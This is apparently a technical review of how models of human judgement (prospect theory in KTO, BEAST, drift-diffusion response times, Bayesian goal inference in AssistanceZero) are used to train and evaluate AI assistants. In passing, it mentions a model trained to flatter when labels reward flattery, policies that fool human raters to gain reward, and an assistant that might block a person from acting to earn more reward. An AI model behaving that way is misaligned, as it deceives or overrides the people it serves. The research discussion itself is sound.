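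The labels, not this formula, determine which replies count as good. They come from people, another model, or existing preference pairs. With pairs, KTO treats the preferred reply as good and the other as bad. In the terms used earlier, the judge is whoever supplies the labels, and prospect theory affects only how much each label counts. If the labels reward flattery, KTO will train the model to flatter. KTO reduces the need for paired comparisons, which are expensive to collect, but it does not replace people with a model of them.

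### What KTO keeps from the theory

| Part | Prospect theory, 1992 | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Money won or lost | Change in the log-probability of a reply |
| Reference point | Often what the person has now | Average change over the model's own replies |
| Value curve | Power of 0.88, with no upper limit | S-shaped, levelling off at both ends |
| Loss aversion | 2.25 | Two weights, both 1 by default |
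| Probability weighting | γ of 0.61 and 0.69 | None |

KTO keeps the reference point and the idea that sensitivity falls with distance from it. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power curve because its exponent made training numerically unstable. They left out probability weighting, arguing that people never see the full range of replies a model could give.

KTO's loss aversion shares only its name with prospect theory's. In the theory, λ applies to any outcome below the reference point. In KTO, the label determines the weight, so a good reply is weighted by λ_D even when r is below z₀. The recommended settings also differ from human loss aversion. After correcting for unequal numbers of good and bad examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues advise giving good replies between 1 and 1.5 times as much total weight as bad ones. They suggest giving bad replies more weight for tasks in which avoiding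 harm matters more, such as preventing toxic replies.

### KTO's original results

The 2024 experiments used models that are now several generations old. On Llama models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, KTO alone did significantly better than DPO alone, with GPT-4 judging the replies. On Pythia models there was no significant difference. KTO also worked well with unbalanced data. Even with 90 per cent of the good examples removed, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO outperformed one trained with DPO.

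Human judges also compared each model's replies with reference answers from the dataset on 214 prompts. They preferred the KTO model's reply 72.9 per cent of the time and the DPO model's 62.1 per cent of the time. The test was small, but it measured people's preferences directly, and the gap was wider than when GPT-4 did the judging.

They changed one part of the formula at a time to find out which parts mattered. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and BBH, a set of harder reasoning tasks.

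| Version | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Standard KTO, equal weights | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| No reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| Curve that levels off only for gains | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| Straight line in place of the curve | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| Bad replies count double | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| Good replies count double | 43.0 | 45.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |

The S-shape clearly helped, and the reference point helped a little. But the version closest to human loss aversion, with λ set so that bad replies count double, lost 22 points on BBH. If KTO worked because it resembled human judgement, a λ closer to the human value should not have lowered the score this much.

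The curve's success can also be explained without psychology. Feedback datasets contain mistakes and contradictions, and a curve that levels off limits their influence. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that when people disagree about two replies, the ideal DPO solution can still favour the minority's choice if the starting model was much more likely to write it. If 60 per cent of people prefer one reply and β is 0.1, this happens when the starting model was more than about 58 times as likely to write the other. With equal weights, KTO moves the model towards the majority's choice. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to do better where the preference data contain little noise and few contradictions.

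The 2024 paper also claims more broadly that DPO and other successful methods already belong to a family of "human-aware losses". The definition is loose, since it requires a value that never decreases as r rises above a reference point, but not loss aversion or an S-shape. Methods in the family outperformed two methods outside it, but the difference was significant only in models with at least 13 billion parameters. This is weak evidence that they did better because they resemble prospect theory.

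### Probability weighting and online training

By 2025, the main comparison had shifted from KTO versus DPO to offline versus online training. KTO and DPO are both normally offline methods, which train on a fixed collection of replies. Online methods have the current model write new replies, score them and repeat. Liu and colleagues report a consensus in recent research that online training can reach better results but takes more computing time and is less stable. They also trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with online and offline versions of KTO, DPO and GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. Against a strong model, the online versions won 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as the offline versions. KTO as first published therefore falls well short of the best training available.

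Two of the three researchers had also worked on KTO, and they restored the probability weighting that it left out. They argue that people overestimate how often a model produces extreme replies and underestimate how often it produces typical ones. For feedback to reflect what people perceive, the training examples should follow the same distorted distribution. Fresh replies from the current model come closer to that distribution than old replies from other models, which would explain why online training works better.

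Their method, humanline, imitates this distribution with offline data by changing an existing formula in two ways. It regularly updates the frozen copy, so that r compares the model with a recent version of itself. It also limits the ratio π/π_ref for every word or word fragment to between about 0.22 and 4.5 before the ratio enters the loss. The original derivation discards words and fragments at random, with a probability that depends on γ. Fixed limits are a faster special case of this, and the researchers chose these values because they worked best in training.

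With these changes, all three methods matched their online versions while training on the old data, and GRPO trained more than six times as fast as online. On mathematics problems, a small model that received new replies only every 64 steps reached the same 59.3 per cent accuracy as one that received them at every step. Results were much worse with replies to which the starting model assigned very low probability. In the mathematics task, updating the frozen copy at every step made training collapse.

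According to Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human*, Ethayarajh says that the Chinese coding model GLM-5 used a related combination, with data from a slightly older version of the model. This suggests that the engineering is useful at scale. The psychological explanation is harder to accept, because most of the improvement came from updating the frozen copy, and the method also worked on mathematics, where the reward depended on correct answers and formatting rather than on anyone's perception. Liu and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning still takes place in human language, but it seems at least as likely that the changes make better use of old data.

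### Whether a curve for money can describe judgements of text

Prospect theory describes how people feel about winning or losing an amount they can see. In KTO and humanline, the corresponding amount is r, the change in the probability of a reply. Readers don't see r and react instead to whether the reply is correct, clear or kind. A dull reply can have a higher r than an excellent one if training has raised its probability more.

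Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the curve for money is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text". Liu and colleagues say they assume that people distort the probabilities of replies the same way they distort the probabilities of monetary prizes, because measuring the distortion over so many possible replies would be intractable.

Researchers could still test part of the question by asking people to choose between a reply of known quality and a lottery over better and worse replies, then fitting α, λ and γ to their choices. This would show whether a bad answer hurts more than a good one pleases, and whether that differs between, say, medical advice and a poem. This can't be determined from KTO's benchmark scores, which measure only how well a curve trains a model. Until someone measures how people value text, it is safer to regard KTO as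 a training method inspired by prospect theory than as a model of the people who read the replies.

### Pre-training a network on a theory's predictions

A theory can contribute more directly by supplying the training examples, with human data then correcting the theory's mistakes. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson et al., 2019) used this approach to predict choices between gambles. Its training examples came from BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools) rather than prospect theory. BEAST combines a gamble's average payout with four rough mental simulations, which reflect tendencies such as assuming the worst outcome or treating all outcomes as equally likely.

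They had good reason to prefer BEAST, the baseline in the 2015 choice prediction competition. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations* recounts that the organisers made sure to include the kinds of problem that prospect theory explains. No model based on prospect theory reached the top ten. BEAST was designed to handle learning from feedback, but *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) found that it also predicted choices better than prospect theory when people got no feedback. On 48 described gambles, its predictions of how many people would choose each option were typically off by 10 percentage points, against 14 for the better of two versions of prospect theory.

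Bourgin and colleagues built their predictor in three steps:

1. They generated about 100,000 new pairs of gambles and had BEAST predict how many people would choose each option.
2. They trained a neural network to reproduce these predictions.
3. They continued training on the competition's small set of human choices, changing the network only slightly at each step so that it kept what it had learned from BEAST.

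On the competition's test problems, the finished network's predictions were typically off by 7 percentage points, compared with 10 for BEAST alone and 27 for a network trained only on the human data. The theory gave the network reasonable initial guesses for problems without human data, and training on the human choices corrected those guesses.

The benefit of pre-training shrinks as data accumulate. Bourgin and colleagues also collected choices13k, a set of about 243,000 human choices on 13,006 problems. With 1 per cent of the training data, the typical error was 13 points with pre-training and 20 without. With all the data, both errors were just under 10 points.

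Even the machine-learning entry that won the 2018 competition relied on theory, because its inputs included BEAST's predictions and the psychological tendencies behind them. Plonsky and colleagues report that the only entry without behavioural theory came 16th of 20. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) also used BEAST, this time for gambles described in words, pre-training models on 20,000 of its predictions before showing them human choices.

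These networks reproduce the quirks of the human data they were last trained on. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) tested a network that was pre-trained on BEAST and then trained further on laboratory participants' choices. Its typical error was 7 points on new laboratory problems but 17 on choices13k, which was collected online. Networks trained on the online data also did worse on laboratory problems.

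The difference was clearest when one gamble was plainly better than the other. Laboratory participants mostly took the better one, while online participants' choices were closer to an even split. Thomas and colleagues suspected that some online participants were guessing. They added guessing and random error to the laboratory network, which cut its error on the online data from 17 points to 12 and accounted for more than half of the discrepancy between the datasets. A policy trained on the online version might therefore treat attentive people as careless.

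## The drift-diffusion model and what response times add

The drift-diffusion model predicts both which option people will choose and how long they will take to choose it, whereas prospect theory and BEAST predict only the choice. Psychologists developed it in the 1970s to explain why people answer some questions faster and more reliably than others. Machine-learning researchers now also use it to estimate, from a person's choices and response times, how strongly that person prefers one option to another. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that a system choosing between a safe, mediocre action and a risky one needs an estimate of how much better the risky action's good outcome is, and a person's choice alone does not provide one.

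### Evidence drifting towards a barrier

Suppose someone watches a cloud of moving dots and has to say whether most of them are moving left or right. Each moment of watching provides a little noisy evidence, some of which points the wrong way. In the model, a running total of evidence starts at zero. It drifts at an average speed v towards one of two barriers, at a and −a, while random noise pushes it up and down. The person answers "right" if the total reaches a first, and "left" if it reaches −a first.

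The drift v reflects how clear the evidence is. The barrier a reflects caution, since someone with a higher barrier waits for more evidence, so their answers are slower but more consistent. The recorded response time also includes non-decision time, which the person spends taking in the question and pressing the key.

If the noise has a variance of 1 per second, the chance that the total reaches the upper barrier first is

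1/(1 + e^(−2av)),

and the mean decision time is

(a/v) tanh(av),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. When v is zero, the mean decision time is a². Psychologists call this simple version the EZ-diffusion model. Fuller versions let the drift, the starting point and the non-decision time vary from one trial to the next.

When people choose according to what they like, v is the difference in value between the two options. The drift-diffusion model's formula for the probability of each choice is then the same as the Bradley–Terry model. Developers commonly use that formula to fit the reward models behind chat assistants, but they ignore the drift-diffusion model's predictions about response times.

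### Why the time reveals the strength of a preference

To combine the two, score each choice as 1 if the person picks the first option and −1 if they pick the second. If P is the chance of picking the first, the mean score is 2P − 1, which equals tanh(av). Dividing this by the mean decision time gives

tanh(av) / [(a/v) tanh(av)] = v/a.

A more intuitive argument gives the same result. At the moment of decision the total is always a or −a, so its average is a times the mean score. The noise averages out to zero, so the same average is also v times the mean decision time. The mean score divided by the mean time is therefore v/a. A person who quickly picks the same option every time has a strong preference.

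Suppose someone with a barrier of 1 prefers chocolate to raisins with a drift of 2, and chocolate to celery with a drift of 3. They choose chocolate 98.2 per cent of the time over raisins and 99.8 per cent of the time over celery. In 50 choices of each kind, they would pick raisins about once and celery probably never, which is too small a difference to show which preference is stronger. But they take 0.48 seconds on average to decide against raisins and 0.33 against celery. Dividing the difference between the two choice probabilities by the average time gives 0.964/0.482 = 2 for raisins and 0.995/0.332 = 3 for celery, which recovers both drifts. Single response times vary a lot, with standard deviations of 0.32 and 0.19 seconds, so one answer of each kind would not be enough to tell which preference is stronger. Over 50 choices of each kind, the gap between the two averages would be nearly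 three times its standard error.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives formulas for how precise such estimates are in large samples, with and without response times. The table applies them to a person with a barrier of 1.

| Drift | Picks the preferred option | Mean decision time | Choices without times that are worth 100 with times |
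|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.92 s | about 120 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 s | about 180 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 s | about 680 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 s | about 3,400 |

Response times add a great deal when nearly every choice goes the same way, but little when a preference is weak, because the choices then vary enough to be informative on their own.

### From moving dots to snacks

The model has been validated for quick, single-step decisions between two options, usually made within a second or two. It does not cover decisions in which someone looks something up, changes their mind or works through several stages.

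Within that domain, psychologists have tested whether the model's parameters measure what they are supposed to measure. In *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* (Dutilh, Annis and colleagues, 2018), the organisers changed some aspect of a two-choice task between conditions, such as its difficulty or how cautious participants were asked to be. Teams of experts who did not know what had changed then had to infer it from the choices and response times. The teams mostly reached similar conclusions, although some conclusions depended on how a team analysed the data. Simple versions of the model did about as well as elaborate ones, which is encouraging for preference learning because it mostly uses the simple version.

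Economists and neuroscientists have extended the model to choices based on value, such as those between foods or between money now and money later. Li and colleagues cite work by the economist John Clithero, who fitted the model to people's yes-or-no answers about single snacks and then used it to predict their choices between pairs of snacks. Its predictions were better than those of a standard choice model that didn't use response times. The parameters therefore carried over from one task to the other, though the tasks were very similar.

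### Learning a person's favourite from choices and times

Li and colleagues give the example of an online shop that shows a customer one product at a time, to buy or skip. Customers skip most products, so it is hard to tell from their choices alone which ones they dislike most. A quick skip suggests a stronger dislike than a slow one.

In their method, a list of features describes each option, and its value to the person is a weighted sum of those features. The system has to learn the weights, which it does in two steps:

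1. For each question it has asked, it divides the person's mean choice score by their mean decision time.
2. It uses linear regression to find the weights that best reproduce these ratios from the features.

The result is the true weights divided by *a*, so it ranks the options in the same order as the true weights. The calculation is fast enough to run while someone is using the system, unlike older methods that fit the whole distribution of response times.

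The researchers built this estimator into an algorithm that tries to find a person's favourite option within a fixed time. The algorithm divides the time into rounds. In each round it asks questions, updates the weights and drops the options with the lowest estimated values, until one remains. Close calls take longer to answer, so asking only about them leaves time for fewer questions.

Li and colleagues tested the algorithm with data from three earlier experiments. In one, 42 people had chosen between gambles over food items. In another, 31 people had compared each of 17 snacks with a reference snack, ten times per snack. In the third, 39 people had chosen between pairs of snacks. The researchers fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant and used it to simulate answers to the algorithm's questions. They ran 300 simulations per participant for each method and time limit.

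On all three datasets, the algorithm picked the wrong favourite less often when it used both response times and choices than when it used choices alone. The researchers report this gain as a spread of error rates across participants, with no single figure. A version that used only choices but concentrated on close comparisons, where choices are most informative, did worse than both. The algorithm did about as well without subtracting the non-decision time, which averaged between 0.4 and 0.7 seconds in these datasets.

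These results describe a favourable case because, although the drifts and barriers came from real people, the answers came from the same model that the estimator assumes. The simulations show how much response times help if people behave as the model predicts, but not how much of that benefit would be lost if people were distracted or answered inconsistently. Li and colleagues acknowledge that response times from crowdsourced participants, whose attention varies, may be unreliable.

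### Extending the method to reward models

The shop's method averages repeated answers to the same question. Data for training a chat assistant rarely allow this, because most pairs of replies appear only once or a few times. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) replaces the averages with predictions from a neural network that can generalise across pairs. It also adds a correction to the loss so that modest errors in these predictions do not distort the learned reward.

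In one test, with 2,000 comparisons and a neural network as the true reward, the mean squared error using both choices and response times was between 9.3 and 10.1 for barriers from 0.5 to 2.5. With choices alone, it rose from 13.1 to 20.2 over the same range. Higher barriers make choices more consistent, so each one is less informative. In another test, on about 500,000 images generated from text prompts, adding response times again made the learned reward more accurate. In both tests, the drift-diffusion model generated the choices and response times. For the images, the preferences came from an existing program that scores pictures.

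Response times could also help when people disagree. Reward models usually pool answers from many anonymous annotators as if they all had the same preferences. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators mildly prefer reply A, with a drift of 1, and 40 per cent strongly prefer reply B, with a drift of 3. If everyone has a barrier of 1, about 53 per cent of the answers favour A. But the average preference is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, which favours B. The choices alone would look the same if everyone slightly preferred A.

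Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show how to recover the average preference even when each person answers only once. They multiply each choice by a weight that is large for fast answers and close to zero for very slow ones, setting the weights so that the weighted choices average to the mean drift. They tested this on the choices and response times from 13,793 decisions by 98 people, who chose between a smaller sum today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. With 5,000 decisions, the estimated direction of the average preference was about 3.6 degrees from the target, which was itself an estimate. With choices alone, the difference was about 6.5 degrees, which was already close.

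*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) makes a related argument about adapting a reward model to a new person from a few examples. It proves that choices alone cannot always identify that person's reward, and that adding response times from the drift-diffusion model makes it identifiable.

The method for pooled answers depends on everyone having the same barrier. Otherwise, a hasty person looks like someone with strong opinions and gets too much weight. A quick answer can also be a guess. *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests* (De Boeck and Jeon, 2019) gives guessing as an important example of a process that invalidates a measurement. Repeated guesses would cancel out in one person's average, but a single quick guess from an anonymous annotator looks the same as a firm preference.

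### When people have to read before they choose

Comparing two long replies is very different from judging a cloud of dots. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds on average to choose between two responses to a deliberately challenging query. They presumably spent most of that time reading and thinking, and people may form a view halfway through and revise it later. The decision therefore has many steps, and the total time depends on the length of the text, the reader's speed and the strength of the preference. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators' median times for a pair of stories of about 500 words each ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The study attributes one annotator's speed to their work as a professional reader. A method that assumed the same barriers for every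 annotator would wrongly attribute that speed to strong preferences.

One reply is to treat reading as part of the non-decision time and subtract it. Sawarni and colleagues accept that the non-decision time may depend on the text. They state that an error in estimating it affects the learned reward only at second order, so a small error would barely change the reward, but this seems too optimistic. If the same error enters both the recorded times and the predicted averages, the correction in their method cancels out, and the estimate is again the mean choice divided by the wrong mean time. With a barrier of 1 and a drift of 2, leaving in 0.05 seconds of reading lowers the estimate from 2 to 0.964/0.532 = 1.81. Leaving in 0.1 seconds lowers it to 1.66. Doubling the leftover reading time nearly doubles the error in the estimate, so the effect is first-order.

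A delay that is the same for every question still keeps the preferences in the right order, which may be why Li and colleagues lost so little by ignoring the delay in choices between snacks. Reading time differs from one pair of texts to the next, so it can change the order. An error of a few seconds in estimating several minutes of reading would also obscure differences of the size shown in the table.

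Kaufmann and colleagues take a more cautious approach. They drop the drift-diffusion model's formulas and keep only the idea that faster answers tend to show stronger preferences. Their method ranks comparisons by response time within groups where the times should be comparable, such as answers from one annotator. It then trains the reward model to predict larger differences in reward for the faster answers. With simulated response times, the method needed only 61 to 83 per cent as much data to match the accuracy of training on choices alone. The gain was smallest when the simulated times came from a drift-diffusion model, which made them noisier.

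They also tried it on real text, using MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared replies to 5,323 prompts. Response times were not a useful sign of preference strength, even after grouping by annotator and text length. Agreement among the four people who judged each pair worked much better, raising the reward model's score on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, by 3 percentage points over training on choices alone. Asking annotators whether their preference was slight or clear gave a gain of 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

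The failure does not rule out using response times for text. MultiPref's annotators also had to rate the strength of their preference, judge the replies on several qualities and justify their answers, and Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that this extra work obscured the signal. A dataset with simpler instructions might give a different result, but according to Echenique and colleagues, the standard preference datasets for language models do not record response times. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) describes a dataset that records both what annotators choose and how they read, including estimates of which words they look at. Such records could help separate the time spent reading from the time spent deciding.

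Long texts weaken the usual argument for response times, which is that collecting them takes no extra effort, whereas asking for more detail does. In the study with the 419-second comparisons, annotators who also marked the passages they liked and disliked took 455 seconds, only 9 per cent longer. Once someone has spent several minutes reading two replies, asking them what was wrong with each one adds little time and is probably more informative than timing them.

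### Interpreting people and replacing them

In preference learning, the drift-diffusion model interprets a person's answers rather than acting as a partner or judge. A live person still answers every question, and the model uses the answer and its timing to estimate how strong that person's preference is. This can reduce the number of questions but not eliminate them. Li and colleagues warn of bias against people who respond slowly, whose preferences a badly calibrated system would treat as weak.

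The model could not replace people here even if it described their decisions perfectly. It specifies how a preference turns into a choice and a response time, but not what anyone prefers. A developer would have to supply the drifts, which are what the developer is trying to learn. The simulated participants in Li and colleagues' tests could answer questions only because real people had first chosen between snacks.

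The model can stand in for people when what matters is how quickly and accurately they answer, which researchers can measure in advance. Xu and Zhang used it this way in the arithmetic study described earlier, training the policy entirely on a simulated user instead of live people. Mental arithmetic often takes more than one step, so this use goes beyond the tasks for which the model has the most support.

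## Bayesian theory of mind and assistants that infer goals

The drift-diffusion model describes single choices between two options. An assistant that helps with a longer task, such as building something, has to infer the person's goal from a series of actions. According to Bayesian theory of mind, people do this when they watch one another by assuming that the other person acts roughly rationally and inferring the goal that best explains what the person did. Some AI researchers have put an assistant in the observer's place and trained it on simulated people whose goals it cannot see.

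### Inferring a goal by Bayes' rule

The observer's inference follows Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

P(goal) is how likely the goal seemed before the person did anything. P(actions | goal) is how likely these actions would be if the person had that goal, and calculating it takes a forward model of how people act. The usual choice is the noisy-rational rule, also called Boltzmann rationality:

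P(a | s, g) = exp(βQ(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b, g)),

where the sum runs over every action b that the person could take. Q(s, a, g) is the value of taking action a in situation s for someone with goal g who continues sensibly afterwards. The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the best action. At zero the person acts at random, and at high values the person almost never makes a mistake. With only two options, the rule is the Bradley–Terry formula again.

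Suppose a woman leaves her house in a town laid out as a grid. The bakery is three blocks east and the post office three blocks north. Each block she walks lowers her utility by 1. An observer thinks both goals are equally likely, sets β to 1, and sees her walk one block east.

1. If she wants the bakery, starting east makes the whole walk three blocks long (Q = −3), and starting in any of the other three directions makes it five (Q = −5). The chance that she goes east is e⁻³/(e⁻³ + 3e⁻⁵) = 0.71.
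2. If she wants the post office, only north gives a walk of three blocks. The chance that she goes east is e⁻⁵/(e⁻³ + 3e⁻⁵) = 0.10.
3. The probability that she wants the bakery is therefore 0.71/(0.71 + 0.10) = 0.88.

A second block east raises the bakery's probability to 0.99. These figures depend heavily on β. The first block would raise the probability only to 0.60 with a β of 0.2, but to 0.998 with a β of 3. With the higher β, the observer would be almost certain of the wrong goal if she wanted the post office and had turned the wrong way.

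### Tests of the theory on observers

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compared the theory with people's judgements in three experiments. In the first, 16 people watched a dot move through a maze with three marked goals. The animation stopped partway, and they rated how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. When the dot went around the wall, participants gave a low rating to any goal the dot could have reached faster through the gap, as the theory predicts.

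In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the dot had been pursuing at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw complete paths and predicted which way the dot would go from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between people's average ratings and the predictions of four models. Three use Bayes' rule with different assumptions about goals, and the fourth is a rule of thumb that uses only the dot's last move.

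| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible stop before the final goal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best correlations are very high, but no single version did well in all three tasks, and the best value of β ranged from 0.5 to 5. The rule of thumb did nearly as well in the first experiment because it makes the same prediction as the full theory on most paths. It failed when the last few moves fitted two goals equally well and only the earlier part of the path could distinguish them.

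People also act on false beliefs. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) extended the model to infer beliefs and desires together. In one scenario, a student looking for lunch walks past a Korean food truck to see what is parked behind a building. He finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. Observers concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find a Mexican truck, although none appeared in the scene.

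Across 73 such scenarios, the model's correlation with the average ratings of 16 people was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A version in which the student always knew where the trucks were reached 0.72 for desires and −0.02 for beliefs. A rule based only on the direction of movement predicted beliefs about as well as the full model, but its correlation for desires was only 0.62. In a further experiment, 176 people inferred the locations of three hidden food carts from the path of someone who could see them. The model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, compared with 0.61 for a rule based on movement.

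The theory has been validated only in a small domain. Each scene had a handful of possible goals and a penalty that depended on distance, and the 2017 analysis left out five scenarios that made no sense as rational behaviour. The experiments also tested how well the theory describes observers, not the people being observed. The researchers designed the paths, so the correlations show that the model's inferences matched the participants', but not that either would have been right about a real walker. An assistant needs a forward model of how its users actually behave. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility that people assume others are rational even in areas where they are not.

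### Assistance games

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant that helps people build houses in a simplified version of Minecraft. Only the person can see the blueprint, so the assistant has to infer the plan from what the person builds and, at the same time, build other parts of the house.

The training follows an assistance game, which computer scientists introduced in 2014 and 2016. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward, which depends on a goal θ that only the person knows. The assistant's policy should maximize the sum over time of the rewards R(s, h, a; θ), where s is the situation, h the person's action and a the assistant's. The assistant has to choose its actions from the history alone.

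Supporters of this approach contrast it with training on people's ratings, where a policy can gain reward by fooling the rater into thinking it is helpful. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the person's true goal, θ, so fooling the person earns nothing. The assistant also gains by resolving its uncertainty about θ, for instance by asking a question or waiting to see what the person does next. These advantages depend on θ being known during training. In practice, the simulator assigns a goal to a simulated person and calculates the reward from that goal. The human model therefore acts as the assistant's partner, and no model of human judgement is needed to score the result.

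Earlier assistance games had at most about ten possible goals. In the Minecraft game, the players build in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 positions with ten types of block, which allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. They earn 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 for each incorrect one.

An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to do almost nothing. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned from the reward mainly to stop placing them. Even with several adjustments, it built only about 7 per cent of the house. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for its own actions, which Laidlaw and colleagues warn could be dangerous because the assistant might then earn more reward by keeping the person from acting.

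Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It adapts AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go, and repeats three steps:

1. The simulator picks a house, and a human model starts building it while the assistant acts alongside.
2. A neural network learns from these sessions to predict the finished house and the person's next action from the history so far. For the house, it gives the probability of each block type at each position.
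3. The assistant uses these predictions to plan its actions by Monte Carlo tree search, as the adaptive menu did.

Applying Bayes' rule to 10⁴⁰⁰ goals one by one would be impossible. The network learns to approximate the result because the best possible prediction of the house from the history is the one Bayes' rule would give for that human model and collection of houses. If the human model is wrong, the network learns to make wrong inferences from what real people do.

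### Choosing the simulated builder

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two were based on the assumption of rationality, one a noisy-rational builder trained with PPO and the other a builder trained with AlphaZero. Three were networks fitted to imitate actions recorded in 18 sessions by five people, with an experienced player as assistant in half of the sessions. The remaining three used piKL, which combines such a network with planning so that the simulated builder favours actions that are both useful and typical of people.

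The table shows the models based on rationality and the best model of each other type. Prediction error is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the action a person took. The last column shows how much of a house the model or a person finished alone in ten minutes.

| Human model | Prediction error | Built in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy-rational (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
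| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% |
| People | – | 80% |

The rational builders were far too good at the task to be accurate models of people. After three minutes, the noisy-rational one had finished 79 per cent of the house, while people had finished 25 per cent. The imitating network predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell well behind people. With planning added, it kept pace with them, partly because Laidlaw and colleagues chose a balance between imitation and planning that matched human speed.

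They then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with all the others. The assistants trained with piKL builders did best, and those trained with rational builders did worst. So the successful system still inferred a hidden goal from actions, as in Bayesian theory of mind, but replaced the theory's account of how people act with a model fitted to data. Data from 18 sessions was enough because the piKL builders also planned towards a known goal.

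### The building study with live people

In simulation, the piKL builder needed 245 actions to build a house alone and 179 with the assistant, which built about a quarter of it. For comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second assistant the way developers often begin training a chat model, first to predict a builder's actions without seeing the blueprint and then to imitate the experienced human assistant. With this second assistant, the builder still needed 241 actions.

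Sixteen people then took part in a live study. Each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with a human expert, in varying order. They did not know which assistant they had.

People needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. Several were impressed by how it responded to corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. It did this without being programmed to, because it infers goals, and breaking a block is strong evidence that the plan leaves that position empty.

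This is one of the clearest cases of transfer to people, since the assistant had trained only with simulated builders. The comparison with the imitating assistant is less impressive than it looks, because that assistant learned from only about nine sessions of expert help. The study included no assistant trained on people's ratings. The participants also had an exact blueprint that never changed. Someone who designs a house while building it has no fixed θ to infer, and an assistant that quickly commits to a guess could get in the way. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to chat assistants, with a language model playing the user.

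### Teaching language models with a Bayesian's guesses

When the possible goals are few enough to list, a program can apply Bayes' rule exactly, and its answers can serve as training examples. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) did this with a simulated flight-booking task. The task has 624 possible users, who differ in how strongly they prefer high or low values of features such as price and number of stops. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user chose.

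The ideal Bayesian program starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely and updates their probabilities after every choice. It recommended the right flight 58 per cent of the time after one round and 81 per cent after five. Human volunteers who played the assistant improved from 39 to 47 per cent. Before Qiu and colleagues trained them, their small language models hardly improved and stayed just above the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

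They trained these models to imitate recorded conversations with the simulated users. In one version, called oracle teaching, the assistant in the conversation always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, called Bayesian teaching, it made the ideal Bayesian's recommendations, many of which were wrong in the early rounds. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations after the final round. The models received no training on hotels or shopping.

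| Model and task | Untrained | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, flights | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| Gemma 2 9B, hotels | 37 | 53 | 66 |
| Gemma 2 9B, web shopping | 54 | 61 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B, flights | 38 | 62 | 75 |
| Llama 3 8B, hotels | 41 | 56 | 65 |
| Llama 3 8B, web shopping | 59 | 63 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, flights | 37 | 53 | 68 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, hotels | 36 | 48 | 59 |
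| Qwen 2.5 7B, web shopping | 43 | 66 | 69 |

The models learned more from the Bayesian's guesses than from the right answers. A likely reason is that the information available in the first round wasn't enough to work out the right answer, so a model trained to give it practises making confident claims without evidence. The Bayesian's guess, by contrast, always follows from the choices seen so far, so a model can learn to derive the guess from those choices.

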